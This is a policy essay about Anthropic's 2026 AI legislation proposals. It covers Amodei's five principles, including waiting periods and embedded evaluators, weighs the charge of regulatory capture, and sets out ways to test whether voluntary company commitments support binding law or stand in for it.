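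Anthropic had reason to worry about vindictive officials. The Pentagon had banned the company in February, and in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Requiring a judge's approval is a sensible protection, but that worry doesn't explain why the draft bill set such a high threshold for danger or why states should lose their powers too. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

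On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation that went further than either the June proposal or the draft:

1. Developers would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could lead the government to block training and internal use.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
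4. A new model could not help build its successors until a waiting period of 60 to 90 days had passed.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

He also reversed the draft's approach to the states. Zvi quotes him as writing that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. In his view "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

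Anthropic took some first steps without waiting for Congress. It delayed training its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days, with an exception for safety work. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the length Amodei wants the law to require. The difference roughly indicates how cautious Anthropic thinks it can be while its rivals have no such rule. The voluntary period is still useful because legislators can learn from it whether a waiting period disrupts research as much as opponents may claim.

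Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, doubted that even the full plan was strong enough, because he thought the proposed waiting periods would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Bullock, who had become much less generous to Anthropic by then, agreed with many of the principles but noted that the only federal bill the company had backed did little of what the essay described. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes both. Bullock is right to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports, because a law constrains a company much more than an essay does.

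### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the firms it is supposed to govern. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking it. To show that they are right, critics would need to establish four things:

1. Anthropic has influence over the rules.
2. The rules would hurt its competitors more than they hurt Anthropic.
3. The people enforcing them would favour the company.
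4. The public would be worse off as a result.

The claim about influence is largely true. Anthropic campaigned for three state laws and wrote a federal bill. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Illinois Senate Passes SB 315* reports that legislators negotiated amendments to the Illinois law directly with the company, but this is a minor website and its claim needs better evidence. But influence alone isn't capture. Legislators have to consult people who understand frontier AI, and many of those people work for AI companies.

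The heaviest duties in the state laws fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's own framework would cover companies that train very large models and either earn that much from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with 20 employees would be exempt from all of these duties. This weakens the argument of Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, that regulation designed for companies that can afford many lawyers lets the leading companies write the rules and shut out competitors.

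The objection is stronger for medium-sized companies. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year whatever the developer's size. That is 2% of revenue for a company whose revenue has just reached $500 million, but only 0.02% for one with $50 billion. A challenger would feel the cost most as it became big enough to threaten the leaders. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

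Hot Air makes the strongest version of the claim about enforcement, alleging that Anthropic, its investors and its founders' relatives directly control the institutions that would do the evaluating. This overstates the case, since funding an organisation or being married to someone who works there is not the same as controlling it. But the ties are a good reason for the government to license evaluators, make them disclose conflicts of interest and stop companies from choosing their own. Le Pogam adds that Amodei has thought hard about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who would control it. That is unfair, since the June essay called for protection against arbitrary decisions, but Le Pogam is right that a regulator with the power to stop a model needs checks of its own.

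Whether the public would lose depends on what the rules do. Some critics think Anthropic wants rules so strict that rivals can't cope, while others think it wants rules so weak that they change nothing. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who hold the second view, warn that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval." A single provision can't easily deserve both complaints. The complaint about weakness fits the October draft much better, since the draft would have raised the threshold for stopping Anthropic's own models and removed state audits. The November principles would slow Anthropic along with everyone else. If the company's lobbyists keep promoting something like the draft while its chief executive publishes essays like the one in November, the charge of regulatory capture will become much more persuasive.

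### Telling a complement from a substitute

Companies best show that their voluntary work supports the law by backing bills that would make their own promises compulsory. A company that hires an independent auditor loses little if the law requires one, and gains a good deal if its rivals must hire one too. Bullock suggested drafting the bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to take a public position on it. The rewritten FRONTIER Act will provide a similar test in 2027 for all six companies that signed the accord. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan wants it to require audits of AI that helps build new AI, the activity that companies have most reason to keep secret.

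The requests a company's lawyers make to Congress are also evidence of whether its voluntary work supports the law or replaces it. If they ask for a federal minimum that states can exceed, the voluntary work can continue alongside stricter state laws. But a company that asks Congress to block stricter state laws, and offers weaker federal duties in return, is using the promise of a federal law to get rid of existing state ones.

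Companies publish both their voluntary policies and the frameworks they file under SB 53, so outsiders can also compare the two. A company's promises are becoming enforceable if the tests in its voluntary policy gradually move into its legal framework, but not if the framework stays thin while the policy remains impressive.

Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's next session. The White House sent its letter against the last version seven months before the accord existed. If the White House writes another letter arguing that Utah needs no law because the companies have already agreed to police themselves, it will be using the accord to block a law.
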